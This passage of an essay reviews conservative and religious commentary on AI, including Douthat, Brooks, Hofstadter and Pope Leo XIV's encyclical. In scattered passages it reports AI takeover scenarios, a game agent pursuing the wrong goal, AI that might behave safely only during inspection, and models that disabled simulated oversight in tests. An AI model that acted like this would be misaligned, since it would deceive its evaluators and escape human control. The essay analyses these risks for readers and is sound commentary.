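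Douthat also questioned how much power intelligence can bring. An AI that sells Coca-Cola slightly better than an advertising agency is impressive, he said, but it does not control a democracy. Kokotajlo agreed completely, and said that forecasters have to go case by case. His team had noted that the United States took a couple of years to turn car factories into bomber factories in the Second World War, and supposed that a superintelligence might turn car factories into robot factories in about six months. If materials, politics or human stubbornness soon limit what intelligence can do, a misaligned AI could do great harm without being able to take over. Douthat offered himself as an example of stubbornness, since he intended to keep hiring a human assistant even if an AI model was better in some respects. But his preference protects only one job, and a general worried about a rival might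 be more willing to use AI.

Douthat was gloomiest about politics, saying that people are very bad at regulating against problems they have not yet profoundly experienced. Someone who wanted limits on AI might therefore have to root for a disaster, perhaps one in which an AI system in charge of some safety protocol made a mistake and many people died. He quickly added that he was speculating. Kokotajlo agreed about human nature but replied that if humans lost control of AI, the experience would come too late to learn from. If Douthat is right about politics, that may help explain why, eight months later, he asked his readers only to pay attention.

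Douthat also pressed Kokotajlo on whether the people building AI expect it to supersede the human race. Kokotajlo answered "Definitely," but then described something milder, a world in which AI systems run everything while humans sip margaritas. He said this idea was extremely common in the industry, unlike the hope of merging with machines, which OpenAI's Sam Altman had written about in a 2017 blog post. Unsatisfied, Douthat said he had the sense that some people in the field think it "speciesist" to care too much about human survival, and would accept our extinction if our successors went on to colonize the galaxy. Kokotajlo confirmed that some people definitely think that.

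The exchange is evidence that such people exist, but not that they are numerous or in charge, especially as Douthat supplied the description and Kokotajlo only agreed with it. The margaritas are troubling because people who have handed everything over to machines are safe only if they could take it back. Douthat imagined a happier version like "Star Trek", in which humans have conquered scarcity but still command the ship. Kokotajlo pointed out that the AI systems would do the planning and exploring, and that humans who tried to help would only get in the way.

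In February 2026 Douthat raised his doubts about AI's makers in an interview with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Noonan drew on that interview when she asked whether the makers still put helping humanity first. The question is reasonable, but Amodei's answer cannot settle much, because an executive who thought humans were expendable would hardly admit it to the Times. Kokotajlo had already warned Douthat against taking the industry's leaders at their word. Loyalty to humanity, like the good character Noonan looked for, would matter mostly after a bad test result, when a person willing to accept human extinction would have less reason to stop.

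### Consciousness as an argument against atheism

In *The atheist and the machine god*, published in the spring while Catholics waited for Pope Leo's encyclical, Douthat sketched three futures for religious belief. AI might convince more people that their minds are merely computers, which would favor atheism. It might make consciousness seem more mysterious, and religion might then attract people who want to insist that humans are exceptional. Or it might leave many people unsettled, neither clearly atheist nor devout, which is how Silicon Valley already strikes him. Under its materialist surface, he finds people who dabble in Buddhist metaphysics, consult Catholic priests or treat their creations with something like worship. Humanity survives in all three futures, so none is a forecast of catastrophe.

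New Savanna's *Douthat, A.I., and Pope Leo* (2026), a blog post that appeared on the same day as the column, identified consciousness as the crucial issue for Douthat. He approaches it through an essay by Richard Dawkins, the biologist and atheist, about his conversations with Anthropic's Claude. At Dawkins's suggestion, Claude spoke to him as a woman called Claudia, and he came away stunned. Douthat attributes much of that reaction to flattery, but he also thinks Dawkins had found a real difficulty for materialists, who hold that everything is physical.

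A Darwinian would suppose that consciousness evolved because it was useful. Claude now seems to do much of what people associate with conscious minds. If Claude is conscious, Douthat argues, then its engineers made a conscious mind without any idea how consciousness works, rather like the farmer in the film "Field of Dreams" who builds a baseball field and finds ghosts playing on it. If Claude is not conscious, then intelligence doesn't require consciousness, and evolution should have produced "zombies", creatures that calculate and speak with no inner experience. Dawkins had suggested that our experience may be an "ornament" with no function. Douthat finds this very unlikely because experience fits so closely with what our bodies do. We see what is in front of us, and when we decide to speak, we usually speak. He concludes that this fit is more probable in a universe where mind is fundamental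 and matter is not everything.

The argument is weakest where it brings in ghosts. People often make things without understanding them. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast did, and parents produce conscious children without a theory of consciousness. Kokotajlo had told Douthat a year earlier that companies train AI systems instead of building them, so the systems can work even though nobody understands how. Nobody can explain consciousness, which is a serious problem for materialism, but a conscious Claude would not make that problem much worse.

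The claim about zombies does not follow either. Sparrows need to flap to fly, even though airplanes do not. Evolution had to build intelligence from living cells with little energy, and consciousness may similarly be how brains of that kind produce intelligence. Claude also learned from an enormous amount of writing by conscious people, so even if it is not conscious itself, its abilities do not show that intelligence could have arisen in a world where nobody had ever been conscious.

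Douthat's argument works much better against the view that experience is an ornament, with no effects of its own. If that were true, natural selection could not have shaped experience, and it would be luck that burns hurt and food tastes good rather than the reverse. But many materialists think experience does have effects. They hold that pain is the brain state that makes us pull a hand away from the stove, so evolution could shape it like anything else. Douthat could ask why that state should feel like anything, and materialists have no agreed answer. Philosophers were asking this long before there were chatbots. Claude makes the puzzle vivid, but it can hardly count as evidence for either side while nobody knows whether it is conscious. Even if mind is fundamental to the universe, Douthat would need much more argument to establish the God of the Catholic Church.

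Whether or not the argument undermines materialism, it has little bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. Douthat had suggested to Kokotajlo that a conscious AI seemed more likely to form a view of its own cosmic destiny and wipe out humanity than one pursuing research for its own sake. Kokotajlo answered that if consciousness means being able to reflect on how you might be wrong, companies will train their systems to have it, because nobody can be really good at difficult work without it. If consciousness is something more that doesn't affect behavior, it doesn't affect the danger either. In Kokotajlo's own scenario, AI kills everyone in pursuit of more and more research, without needing any view of its cosmic destiny.

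Beliefs about consciousness could still affect how people behave toward AI. Douthat expects many people to approach a powerful AI as the ancients approached an oracle, unsure what it is but unable to escape awe. If a chatbot could affect Dawkins this way, it may well affect a minister or a general, and Kokotajlo's scenario depends on officials who keep giving AI systems more authority because the systems say the right things. Consciousness also matters to the idea that machines could be worthy successors to humans. If the machines had no experience, nobody would be there to enjoy the future they built, so anyone who would welcome that future has to bet that they are conscious. Douthat does not make this point, but his uncertainty about Claude is a good reason not to take the bet.

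His view does not seem to have hardened after that. Douthat's *When is it wrong to use artificial intelligence?* took up AI skeptics' complaint that Pope Leo's encyclical had not gone far enough, but its title asks about the ethics of using AI, not whether companies should be building it. Later in 2026 he left the Times to become a correspondent for the television program "60 Minutes". First Things' *The Douthat Decade* described the news as a hammer blow to "conservative Christian nerds". His columns had grown more urgent since 2025, when he could set Kokotajlo's scenario aside after two hours, but he did not go on to call for a pause.

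### Brooks and the skills that machines lack

Brooks was more confident at first. In his column *In an age of AI, major in being human*, Brooks (2023) told college students to look for classes that would teach them what machines could not copy, such as a distinct personal voice, the ability to give a good speech, childlike creativity, unusual worldviews, empathy and a feel for the situation one is in. He thought AI might matter most for its failures, from which people would learn what they are and what they can contribute.

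Brooks's advice may have been good for students, but as an account of human nature it depended on what chatbots were bad at in February 2023. By 2026 one chatbot had charmed Richard Dawkins, and others were inventing religions on Moltbook. Brooks recommended Stoicism and Thomism as a defense against conventional thinking, but chatbots are trained on a large part of human writing, which includes both. If we learn who we are from what AI cannot do, the answer changes with every new model and may narrow each time.

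Brooks had first thought of AI as perhaps as big as the mobile phone, but he soon compared it to the Industrial Revolution, with "great dangers" to match. That spring he said on PBS that AI was "100 times more important" than anything else under discussion (Haas, 2023, *Reflections on A.I. in the wake of David Brooks's comments last week*). In July he wrote about a scientist who had frightened him.

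The scientist was Douglas Hofstadter, who studies the mind and wrote "Gödel, Escher, Bach". In a 2018 essay, Hofstadter argued that translation software processed text without understanding it. Brooks (2023), in *'Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed'*, says the essay made him happy because he had become an AI "limitationist". He believed that AI would be a wonderful tool but lacked understanding, emotions, desires and a body, and that it therefore would not replace us or "wake up one day wanting to conquer the world". Then he heard Hofstadter say on a podcast that some of his own core beliefs were collapsing, and that AI might soon be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to cockroaches.

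Brooks telephoned Hofstadter, who explained that intelligence is the ability to find the essence of a complicated situation, which people mostly do by analogy. For example, if you tell a writer you have not read his column and he says he never wanted you to read it anyway, you think at once of sour grapes. Hofstadter said that AI could not reliably do this kind of thing two years earlier but now did it all the time. He saw no grounds for denying that AI thinks if it does what thinking does. He also believes that consciousness comes in degrees and that all thinking involves some consciousness, so he expected we would have to accept that the machines are a little conscious.

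Brooks objected that chatbots were piggybacking on human thought. He argued that people build up understanding from babyhood, through love, loss and moral failure, and that some of it ends up in language, which the machine then rearranges. This is a good reply to Hofstadter's claim about consciousness, which depends on his own theory that thinking is enough for it. But it doesn't do much to answer his fear, because a machine that learned from human thought may still outdo humans. Brooks seems to have felt this, since he ended the conversation still holding the limitationist view, but "a lot less fervently" than the week before.

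Brooks was moved largely because the warning came from Hofstadter. When technology executives predict human-level AI, Brooks suspects that they don't understand how deep the human mind is, and he could not say that of Hofstadter. This is a sensible way to decide which of Douthat's explorers to believe, because Hofstadter was not raising money for AI and would have preferred to be wrong. But his change of mind was less sudden than Brooks thought. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a set of excerpts from the podcast, notes that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014, so ChatGPT may mostly have strengthened a fear he already had.

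Before Hofstadter alarmed him, Brooks had mistakenly inferred that AI was safe because it lacked desires and self-awareness. But the game-playing agent that ran past the coin presumably had no desires either, and it still pursued the wrong goal. Even if limitationists are entirely right about the inner life of machines, a machine could still cause a fatal accident.

His confidence later returned. According to *Critique of 'Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn't' by David Brooks*, a reply to another of his Times columns, he argued that AI will never replace human intelligence but named no testable ability that it would never have. If so, his claim avoided the problem with his 2023 list but was harder to check. By July 2025, in *Junk food for the mind*, Brooks was "generally optimistic" about AI in science, medicine and tutoring, but he worried about "excellence without effort", the illusion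 that people can think well without hard work. He drew on a study that he admitted was very small and not yet peer-reviewed.

Brooks became a staff writer at the Atlantic after 22 years as a Times columnist, according to Comment's *David Brooks*. In 2023 he had told people to cultivate the kinds of thinking that AI was bad at. In a June 2026 essay for the Atlantic, he supposed instead that intelligence itself would be abundant, and put his hopes in the will to use it for improvement. "When intelligence is plentiful, volition is valuable", he wrote, as quoted in Political Wire's *The People Who Will Thrive in the AI Age* (2026). A longer extract in The Common Reader's *Will Imagination be the Key to Thriving in the Age of AI?* includes his fear that some people would use AI to think more and others, perhaps most, to think less, until society began to look like "two different species", one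 of them a "mental underclass". This is a serious social worry, but it assumes that humans will still be running things.

### Worth that does not depend on ability

In the Hofstadter column, Brooks describes wanting to "build a wall" around the part of the mind that produces emotions and inspiration, and to declare that no machine will ever replicate it. Then he imagines a technologist whispering that there is nothing special in there. This can hurt Brooks because he has tied human value to something humans have and machines lack. If a machine turned out to have it too, he would have to grant the machine the same standing or think less of people. The same difficulty arises without AI, because a newborn baby or a man with advanced dementia lacks most of the skills on Brooks's list, and Brooks would surely not say that either matters less.

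A Christian who believes that God gives every person a soul and a worth that does not depend on ability does not need to find something that machines can't do. Even if machines write better novels, prove harder theorems and comfort the sick more patiently than people do, that is no evidence against the belief. But human achievements are no evidence for it either, and someone who does not believe in God has no reason to accept it. Theologians have also often located the image of God in human reason, and the views of those who still do are about as vulnerable to advances in AI as Brooks's.

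Douthat's own position is mixed. He told Kokotajlo that he had a religious answer to the question of what humanity is for, but saved it for another conversation. In "The Atheist and the Machine God" he uses human consciousness as evidence that there is more to the universe than matter. A conscious machine would weaken the contrast he draws between Claude's intelligence and our experience, but it would not refute the belief that humans have souls. People could still lose that belief without a valid argument against it, as in the first of his three futures, where they stop believing in the soul because they have met a helpful chatbot.

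Secular humanists, too, can separate human worth from intelligence, by holding that people matter because they can suffer, love and want to go on living. Brooks comes close to this view when he speaks of the "subjective part of the human spirit". On this view, a brilliant machine without experience would not lower anyone's worth. A conscious machine would deserve some consideration of its own, which may be inconvenient but would not lower human worth either.

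These beliefs matter when someone proposes that humans should make way for superior AI successors, though none of them makes a misaligned AI less dangerous. Brooks found some technologists "oddly sanguine" about being surpassed, and was glad that Hofstadter was at least horrified. A humanist who values people for their intelligence has trouble explaining that horror, because by that standard a superintelligence would be worth more than we are. Someone who believes that each person has a God-given worth can answer that nothing the successors achieved would make up for the people they replaced. An atheist can give much the same answer on the grounds that those people wanted to live.

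## The conservative argument over Pope Leo's encyclical on AI

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, is a defense of human worth. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industry and labor. The Vatican released the new encyclical on 25 May, and conservatives were quarreling over it within days. Some thought the pope should have told people to stop building AI. Others thought he had failed to see how strange AI is, or had borrowed the left's fears about it.

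### What Leo wrote

Leo opens with two building projects from the Hebrew Bible. At Babel, people who share one language try to build a tower that reaches heaven, and God stops them by confusing their speech and scattering them. In the book of Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court returns to Jerusalem and organizes its people to rebuild the ruined walls. Leo writes that "the primary choice is not between a 'yes' or 'no' to technology" but between these two ways of building. He uses Babel to represent a power that wants to dominate the heavens and sacrifices human dignity to efficiency, and Jerusalem to represent people who work together before God. Yuval Levin, a conservative writer on politics and culture, quotes these passages in The New Atlantis' *Idols of the Valley* and remarks that they are not specifically about AI.

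Leo asks everyone to abandon "yet another Tower of Babel", so he thinks some projects should stop. But his contrast between Babel and the rebuilding of Jerusalem is not enough to identify which ones. A reader who thinks superintelligence is the tower may take it as a call to halt, while an engineer at an AI company could accept every word and decide that her company is rebuilding Jerusalem. Cameron Berg, who founded a group that studies AI consciousness, proposed a test in a Wall Street Journal op-ed excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *WSJ* (2026). He reads Jerusalem as a project governed by the people who will have to live with the result. By that test, a handful of companies racing one another with no public accountability are building Babel, however good their intentions.

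Leo declines to define AI but lists what it lacks. AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love or responsibility means. They "do not understand what they produce", and what people call their learning is statistical adjustment to data and feedback. They also have no conscience, because they do not judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences. He grants that they often surpass people in speed and computing capacity.

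The point about conscience has the most to do with safety. The Week's *AI*, a digest of commentary, quotes Leo's objection to entrusting AI with "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions". The objection makes sense if nothing inside the machine can take responsibility for what it does. But AI's lack of feeling is not reassuring, for the same reason that Brooks was wrong to be reassured by its lack of desires.

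Berg objected to Leo's confidence that AI has no inner life, which Leo asserts in one paragraph without argument. In the same encyclical, Leo apologizes for the Church's long toleration of slavery, which included fifteenth-century papal bulls that authorized it and an 1866 Holy Office ruling that it did not violate natural or divine law. Berg thinks Leo risks a similar error with AI. If Leo is mistaken, he has wronged the AI systems. Berg admits that the cases differ, since a slave's humanity was obvious and the moral standing of an AI system is speculative. His complaint is fair, especially as Leo himself writes that even the designers of these systems have "only a limited understanding" of how they work.

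Leo also wants people to "disarm" AI. Tech Brew's *AI gets a papal smackdown* explains this as freeing AI from a competitive mentality, in business as well as in war. This is close to Amodei's worry that the prize is too glittering for anyone to hold back, because competition makes even careful companies hurry. Rivals who disarm also need some way to check on each other. In a passage about peacemaking quoted in The Lamp's *We Have to Do It Ourselves*, Leo asks for "credible institutions, verifiable guarantees, patient negotiations". That is a better start than Noonan's World Congress, though someone would still have to work out what would count as a verifiable guarantee about a data center.

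Leo comes closest to discussing superintelligence when he criticizes transhumanism, the hope of using technology to take humans beyond their natural limits. Peter Wolfgang (2026), in *Pope Leo*, cites Leo's warning that once people treat the human being "as something to be perfected or surpassed", they will more easily accept that some lives are worth less than others. This is a good answer to the people Douthat asked Kokotajlo about, who would accept human extinction, but it does not address an AI system that replaces humans when nobody wanted it to.

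Leo does write about alignment, but the problem he addresses is whose values AI should have. Berg credits him with seeing that much of alignment consists of a few San Francisco laboratories putting their own values into systems that affect billions of people. Wolfgang quotes a related sentence, in which Leo asks what "vision of the human person and society" a system's data and models contain. Nobody disagreed about what the coin-collecting agent should do, but training still failed to teach it to do that. A company could likewise take all of the Church's advice about values and still end up with a system that had learned something else.

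Readers who expect AI to become much more powerful found the encyclical disappointing. John Clark Levin, in *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, calls it wise and practical but notes that it focuses on today's technology. He hopes the Church will go on to the more urgent questions that future AI will raise. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* is harsher. It argues that retraining, which Leo recommends for workers who lose their jobs to AI, can help when one industry shrinks but would do little if AI took over work on the scale that AI companies hope for.

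### Chris Olah at the launch

Leo presented the encyclical in the Vatican's Synod Hall alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its research into how AI models work internally. According to The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered*, no leader of a major AI company had argued on so large a platform that the laboratories should not steer AI alone. Olah conceded that the laboratories' incentives can pull researchers away from doing the right thing. "We need moral voices that the incentives cannot bend," he said, as Fortune (2026) reported. He asked religious communities, civil society, scholars and governments to look closely at AI, as Leo had.

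This admission supports outside control even if nobody is accused of bad character. But a moral authority can be completely independent and still have no effect. Popes do not audit models or license data centers, and of the groups Olah named, only governments can make a company stop.

Olah's description of AI also fits poorly with Leo's. He said that engineers do not design AI systems as they would a bridge or an airplane. The systems are "grown" on a structure loosely modeled on the brain, from a huge body of human thought and speech, and their makers only partly understand them. The Decoder's *At the launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* reports that he saw signs of introspection in them. This may not strictly contradict Leo, since a model might report accurately on its own workings without feeling anything. For safety, the makers' limited understanding matters more than the introspection,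 because an inspector can compare a bridge with its plans, but nobody has such plans for a large AI model.

### Walther and Compact: the pope should have said no

Matthew Walther, who edits the Catholic magazine The Lamp, asked in his New York Times column why the pope was not "going to war" against AI. Excerpts in New Savanna's *Eh?* (2026) show that he rejects advice about using AI ethically because he considers it "unambiguously evil". He likened Olah's presence at the launch to Leo XIII inviting John D. Rockefeller to hear him speak on the dignity of labor. Newser's *Op-Ed* quotes him calling the encyclical "disappointingly measured and cautious".

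Walther also thinks that Leo misread the story of Babel. He writes that its lesson is "Don't build it!", not that the builders should have consulted more stakeholders. His reading fits Genesis better, since God ends the project and nobody advises the builders on how to build responsibly. But the Bible also contains buildings that God wants, which is why Leo brought in Nehemiah, and the Babel story alone cannot establish that AI should not be built.

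His reasons for calling AI evil have little to do with catastrophe. He fears it will lead people to value human life even less. He thinks algorithms are displacing a humane profession in medicine, for example, and that people excuse this by talking about "access". In his longer essay for The Lamp, he complains that the encyclical would not give a programmer second thoughts about his industry, or make a doctor wonder whether it is vicious to have patients describe their symptoms to a chatbot. He compares Leo's view of AI to the usual view of food dye, as a product for Europeans to regulate and Americans to leave alone. He asks what the glory of our humanity means, if not that computers should never read, write, think or teach for us.

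It could mean that people matter whether or not they do these things themselves. A man who dictates his letters to a secretary is no less human, and on the Christian view his worth never depended on writing them. Walther also dismisses the case for AI in medicine too quickly, since a patient who lives hours from the nearest doctor has a real problem with access. AI could do everything Walther dislikes while remaining entirely under human control, so a reader he persuades has a reason to avoid using it but not yet to expect a disaster.

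He is more convincing when he asks for something specific. His wife pointed out that Leo could have banned or restricted AI in Catholic schools, or required students to write their exams by hand. The pope cannot regulate OpenAI, but he has authority over Catholic schools and could have acted there without waiting for any government.

Walther has given up on direction from Rome and wants lay Catholics to act for themselves by putting down their phones, reading more books, taking long walks and talking to one another in parks and bars. He expects a Christian cultural movement centered on the Mass to develop in the coming decades. These habits may well preserve a way of life, but they would not protect anyone from an engineered virus or an AI system that escaped control, either of which could kill people who had never owned a smartphone.

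Compact's *What Pope Leo Should Have Said About AI* comes closer to the case for a pause. It accuses Leo of accepting technological development as the natural course of events, and of being calmer about it than most Americans are. The public has had large language models for less than one presidential term, and the author asks why we must already call this the age of AI when it could be an "age of resistance."

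Leo's assumption that we must learn to live with AI is reasonable if it covers only existing models. Companies have released models that anyone can download, and nobody could now recall every copy. Superintelligence would take more research, more chips and many more decisions, any of which people could still make differently. A reader who extends Leo's assumption to superintelligence has given up on a pause without considering one, much as Noonan seemed to do when she replaced the image of the bitten apple with that of a tsunami.

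### Douthat and Levin: an ordinary answer to a strange technology

In his response to the encyclical, "Pope Leo Isn't Standing Athwart the Singularity", Douthat argued that Leo treats AI as an important but normal technology and misses the "sheer weirdness" that its enthusiasts talk about. He contrasted AI with the printing press and the steam engine, which changed the world without immediately making people ask what consciousness is. The title refers to the magazine National Review, which William F. Buckley founded to stand "athwart history, yelling Stop", and to the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself faster than humans can follow.

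Whether AI is conscious has little bearing on how dangerous it is, but a strange ability to detect testing would matter. When steam engines exploded, engineers could find out why and write a safety code for boilers, without worrying that a boiler would run safely only during inspections. If AI systems can detect when they are being tested, regulators using the usual methods may certify a dangerous system as safe.

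Douthat also complained that Leo's proposals, like those in many earlier Vatican documents, assume "a benign social-democratic world authority that conspicuously doesn't exist". This is a serious objection to the encyclical, and it applies at least as strongly to a worldwide pause. Countries can make a treaty without a world government, as they have on nuclear weapons, but they have to want the treaty, and an appeal to humanity's common good will not by itself persuade them.

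Yuval Levin agrees with Douthat that Leo XIV underestimated the subject, and explains more fully what is missing. He points out that Leo XIII wrote about industrial capitalism near the end of the nineteenth century, when its benefits and cruelties were plain, while Leo XIV is writing near the beginning of AI. Much of the encyclical is about older digital problems such as data privacy, online sexual exploitation and age limits for devices. When Leo does turn to AI, he describes it only by what it is not. Levin, who is Jewish and sympathetic to Catholic social teaching, suspects that Leo's denials are right but finds them too confident for someone who says he cannot define AI.

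Levin thinks that AI is essentially a breakthrough in language. People used to have to translate their instructions into code for a computer and then translate the results back. Large language models have learned the patterns of human writing so thoroughly that people can now give instructions and get results in plain English. As far as anyone can tell, the models answer questions without the thinking a person would do. This raises the questions of whether what they do is still a kind of thinking, whether human thought is more than a game with language, and whether a model that gives better answers than we do is better at what we use thinking for. Levin expects good answers to these questions to favor Leo's view of human beings, but he objects that Leo assumes those answers instead of arguing for them.

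This gives Levin a new use for the story of Babel, in which God divided human language to stop the builders. AI removes those divisions, he suggests, almost as if it reversed the punishment. People may then wonder whether they can create something as great as what God created, or even something like a god. Levin tends to find the question silly but says AI's makers are increasingly asking it. Wolfgang quotes a report in which Rayan Krishnan, the head of a company that tracks AI performance, says people talk matter-of-factly about building a "machine God". Krishnan is one executive describing what other people say, but his account is better evidence than Noonan had for her similar charge in 2023.

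Levin therefore wanted Leo to write about idolatry. By his count, Leo mentions it only twice, once to condemn "the idolatry of profit" and once to advise people neither to demonize nor to idolize their tools. Levin is staggered that profit is the only idol Leo can find in an age full of them. He cites Psalm 115, which describes idols of silver and gold with mouths that cannot speak and eyes that cannot see, and warns that those who make them or trust in them will become like them. Levin sees this danger in AI, which seems human without having any human experience. He warns that people who raise it above themselves may become "little more than tools" themselves.

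In Levin's account, the God of the Bible asks people to live in a way that forms the mind, heart and soul, which is hard work but makes them capable of a good life and worthy of it. Idols tempt people by offering the benefits of that life without the work, and AI can do the same. A student who has AI write her essay gets the essay but not what she would have learned by writing it. Levin's remedies are mostly old religious ones, including rules that restrain appetite, days of rest, and the discipline of family, study, work and worship.

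The argument requires a way to tell formative work from drudgery, because most inventions are shortcuts and some, such as the washing machine, don't harm anyone's soul. Levin allows for this by limiting the charge to AI "used a certain way", but he leaves parents, teachers and employers to work out which way he means.

It is also incomplete as an argument about catastrophe. The psalmist mocks idols for being unable to do anything, so they can hurt only the people who trust them, whereas an AI system that acts in the world could hurt everyone else too. Levin does not predict such harm. He is "pretty sure" the world will not end tomorrow and thinks everyone should calm down.

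His point about shortcuts still bears on whether humans could stay in control. Officials who let AI do their thinking for long enough would lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes. The trusting officials in Kokotajlo's scenario would be even less inclined to check systems they half worshipped. Idolatry might explain why nobody was checking, but the psalm is no guide to whether the systems would abuse that trust.

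### The Wall Street Journal: the pope is too gloomy

The Journal's editors welcomed Leo's defense of human agency but not his "faith in the state". In *Pope Leo's AI Manifesto* (2026), they complained that he mostly recites pessimistic prophecies and largely dismisses benefits such as faster and cheaper drug development. Leo asks for rules on algorithms that affect credit, hiring and access to services, and for taxes, social protection and industrial policy. The editors thought this sounded like Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. They replied that Western governments already take as much as half of national income and regulate nearly all business. They also argued that new technology has historically spread information and raised living standards, especially for the poor, while regulation shields established companies from competition and concentrates power further.

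The complaint about benefits is exaggerated, since Leo does write that AI offers "tangible benefits across many fields". The argument about established companies is stronger, because a big bank can afford the lawyers that a rule on credit algorithms would require and a small lender may not. But it applies less to limits on the most powerful AI systems, which only a few very rich companies can build. The good record of past technology is also less reassuring than it seems, because no earlier invention could have worked against its owners while appearing to obey them.

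Barton Swaim, a Journal columnist, called the pope a doomer, according to The Week. The word usually describes someone who expects AI to kill everyone, which is not what Leo fears. Swaim also wrote that "nobody yet understands the moral import of AI" and that calls for governments to regulate it are incoherent and dangerous. If so little is understood, though, nobody knows that it is safe to leave the companies alone. Noonan started from a similar premise in 2023 and concluded that development should stop. Swaim's premise is a good reason to avoid detailed rules that might soon look foolish, but it also supports outside testing, which would help people understand AI better.

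He also objected that Leo was echoing left-liberal orthodoxy, and asked what a grand moral pronouncement is for if it does not offend "honored cultural arbiters". But a view can be popular on the left and still be correct. Parts of the encyclical also conflict with progressive views. Leo calls abortion and euthanasia gravely wrong and describes the family as founded on the union of a man and a woman. The encyclical offended some technology founders too, including Blake Scholl, who called it a "bad take".

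*Whose Dominion?*, a Protestant critique in American Reformer, faulted the pope and the Journal for arguing only over whether the state, the market or the international community should administer AI. This fairly describes their dispute over credit and hiring rules, but a reader could side with either the pope or the editors without deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence at all.

### The conservative defense

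Wolfgang, who runs a Connecticut organization that campaigns for the traditional family, thought many right-leaning critics were not taking a major teaching document seriously. Some had called Leo's phrase "structures of sin" Marxist, though he took it from John Paul II, who helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe. Wolfgang reads the encyclical as pro-life throughout and thinks Leo condemns an antihuman ideology, which he carefully separates from the technology.

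That is a reasonable reply to Walther, because a Catholic can reject the wish to surpass humanity and still want software that detects strokes. It is less helpful on misalignment, which can happen without anyone holding an antihuman ideology. Wolfgang also admits that he and Leo may have different things in mind. When Leo warns about disinformation, Wolfgang thinks of Hunter Biden's laptop, and he is probably right that Leo did not. Readers who interpret a text so differently can all agree with it without resolving much of their disagreement.

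Jay Richards defended the encyclical in The Daily Signal's *Pope Leo’s Message in ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (2026) but rejected centralized global regulation of AI as a way to carry it out. He argued that such regulation would almost surely become a tool of the powerful, and recalled a February 2020 conference held by the Pontifical Academy for Life, where executives from IBM and Microsoft signed a statement favoring "new forms of regulation". Richards shared the Journal's suspicion of regulation but supported it with subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do for themselves.

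Subsidiarity also gives larger bodies the jobs that smaller ones cannot do. A school can decide whether its pupils may use chatbots, but no school, state or single country can stop someone abroad from building a dangerous system. So although subsidiarity counts against a global office for AI in general, it may support an international agreement on the most dangerous systems. Richards's history is a good reason to keep the companies from writing that agreement.

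Christian Daily's *Read this before being tempted to dismiss the Pope's AI warning* addresses conservatives who might stop reading at the word "regulatory". The article grants that Leo sets off "a few landmines" for them, including his rejection of free-market absolutism and his remark that just-war theory is outdated. But it argues that Leo does not reject AI and wants human dignity, justice and wisdom to govern it.

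Other defenders admired the moderation that Walther hated. A writer for UnHerd (2026) called the encyclical "timely, bold and extremely sensible" and contrasted it with "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's term for dire warnings that work as advertising. On this view, AI executives have set the terms of the debate by exaggerating both the promise and the danger, and Leo has refused to go along. Nathan Schneider likewise argues in *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses* (2026) that a central aim of the encyclical is to counter the secular apocalypses of AI culture. A financial interest in AI is a good reason to be suspicious of someone's frightening predictions, but that is no reason to dismiss warnings from people such as Kokotajlo and Hofstadter, who had much less to gain from them.

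### Dignity, catastrophe and the uses of the encyclical

*Magnifica humanitas* is about human dignity, and catastrophic risk is at most a minor theme. Sohrab Ahmari (2026) even thought that it "only incidentally concerns the promise and peril of the AI revolution". That is a slight overstatement, since many of its 245 paragraphs are about AI. But most of the harms Leo describes could happen even if AI never became more capable than it is now and never disobeyed anyone. Workers would still lose their jobs, children would still mine minerals for the hardware, and lonely people might still lose the desire for real company. The Evangelical writer Russell Moore, who endorsed the encyclical, thought Leo was worried that people will become more like machines, not that machines will outpace people.

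Someone who wants a pause can cite Leo's reasons for rejecting a future in which something better replaces humanity, and for objecting when companies and armies race. He gives no evidence that superintelligence would kill anyone, so a columnist who claims it would has to find support elsewhere. He also says that the choice is not between yes and no to technology, which makes him awkward to cite in favor of a permanent ban.

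Opponents of a pause can fairly quote that statement and his remarks on AI's benefits, but they would be wrong to treat his focus on today's technology as a finding that the danger is imaginary. Catholics owe a pope's moral teaching serious attention, but whether training gives AI systems hidden goals is a question for experiments, not an encyclical. His denial that AI understands anything does not settle it either, because some models disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests, whether or not they understood what they were doing.

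Leo's objection to letting AI make irreversible decisions is probably the most useful passage for a writer worried about catastrophe. The word "lethal" suggests that he was thinking mainly of weapons, and he was writing about decisions that machines make. Humans would decide to build a superintelligence, but that decision would also be irreversible if they could not switch the system off. A columnist who extends Leo's principle to that decision should present the argument as his own, since Leo did not make it.

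## Evangelical and Orthodox writers on AI as a spiritual danger

Protestant and Orthodox writers who fear AI often conflate three claims. They say that AI may kill us, and that even if we survive, it may deform us by making us lonelier, lazier or less able to think. Some also say that real demons could act through it. In November 2025 the New York Times billed an interview with the English novelist Paul Kingsnorth as an argument that technology is killing us "physically and spiritually" (Currier, 2025). But the physical and spiritual claims need different evidence. A chatbot could wreck a marriage without killing anyone or involving a demon, and an engineered virus would kill people whatever their spiritual condition.

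### Becoming like machines

Russell Moore, an Evangelical, worries mainly that AI will deform people. In *All Christians Should Listen to Pope Leo on AI* (2026), a column for Christianity Today, he agrees with the encyclical that the danger is less that AI will become too humanlike than that "human beings will become more like machines". His evidence is a change in how people sin. Teenagers have less sex and drink less, and casinos are emptier, and Moore thinks this is because people have swapped sex for pornography, the bar for smoking marijuana alone, and the poker table for online betting. This may be true, but phones and the internet caused most of these changes before chatbots were common, so they are better evidence about the effects of screens than of AI.

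Noonan found pride in the story of Eden. Moore finds both pride and fear in the story of Babel, whose builders want to make a name for themselves and fear being scattered. He sees the same mixture in technology leaders who hope to live forever while building bunkers. The fear he means is mostly of death, weakness and being forgotten.

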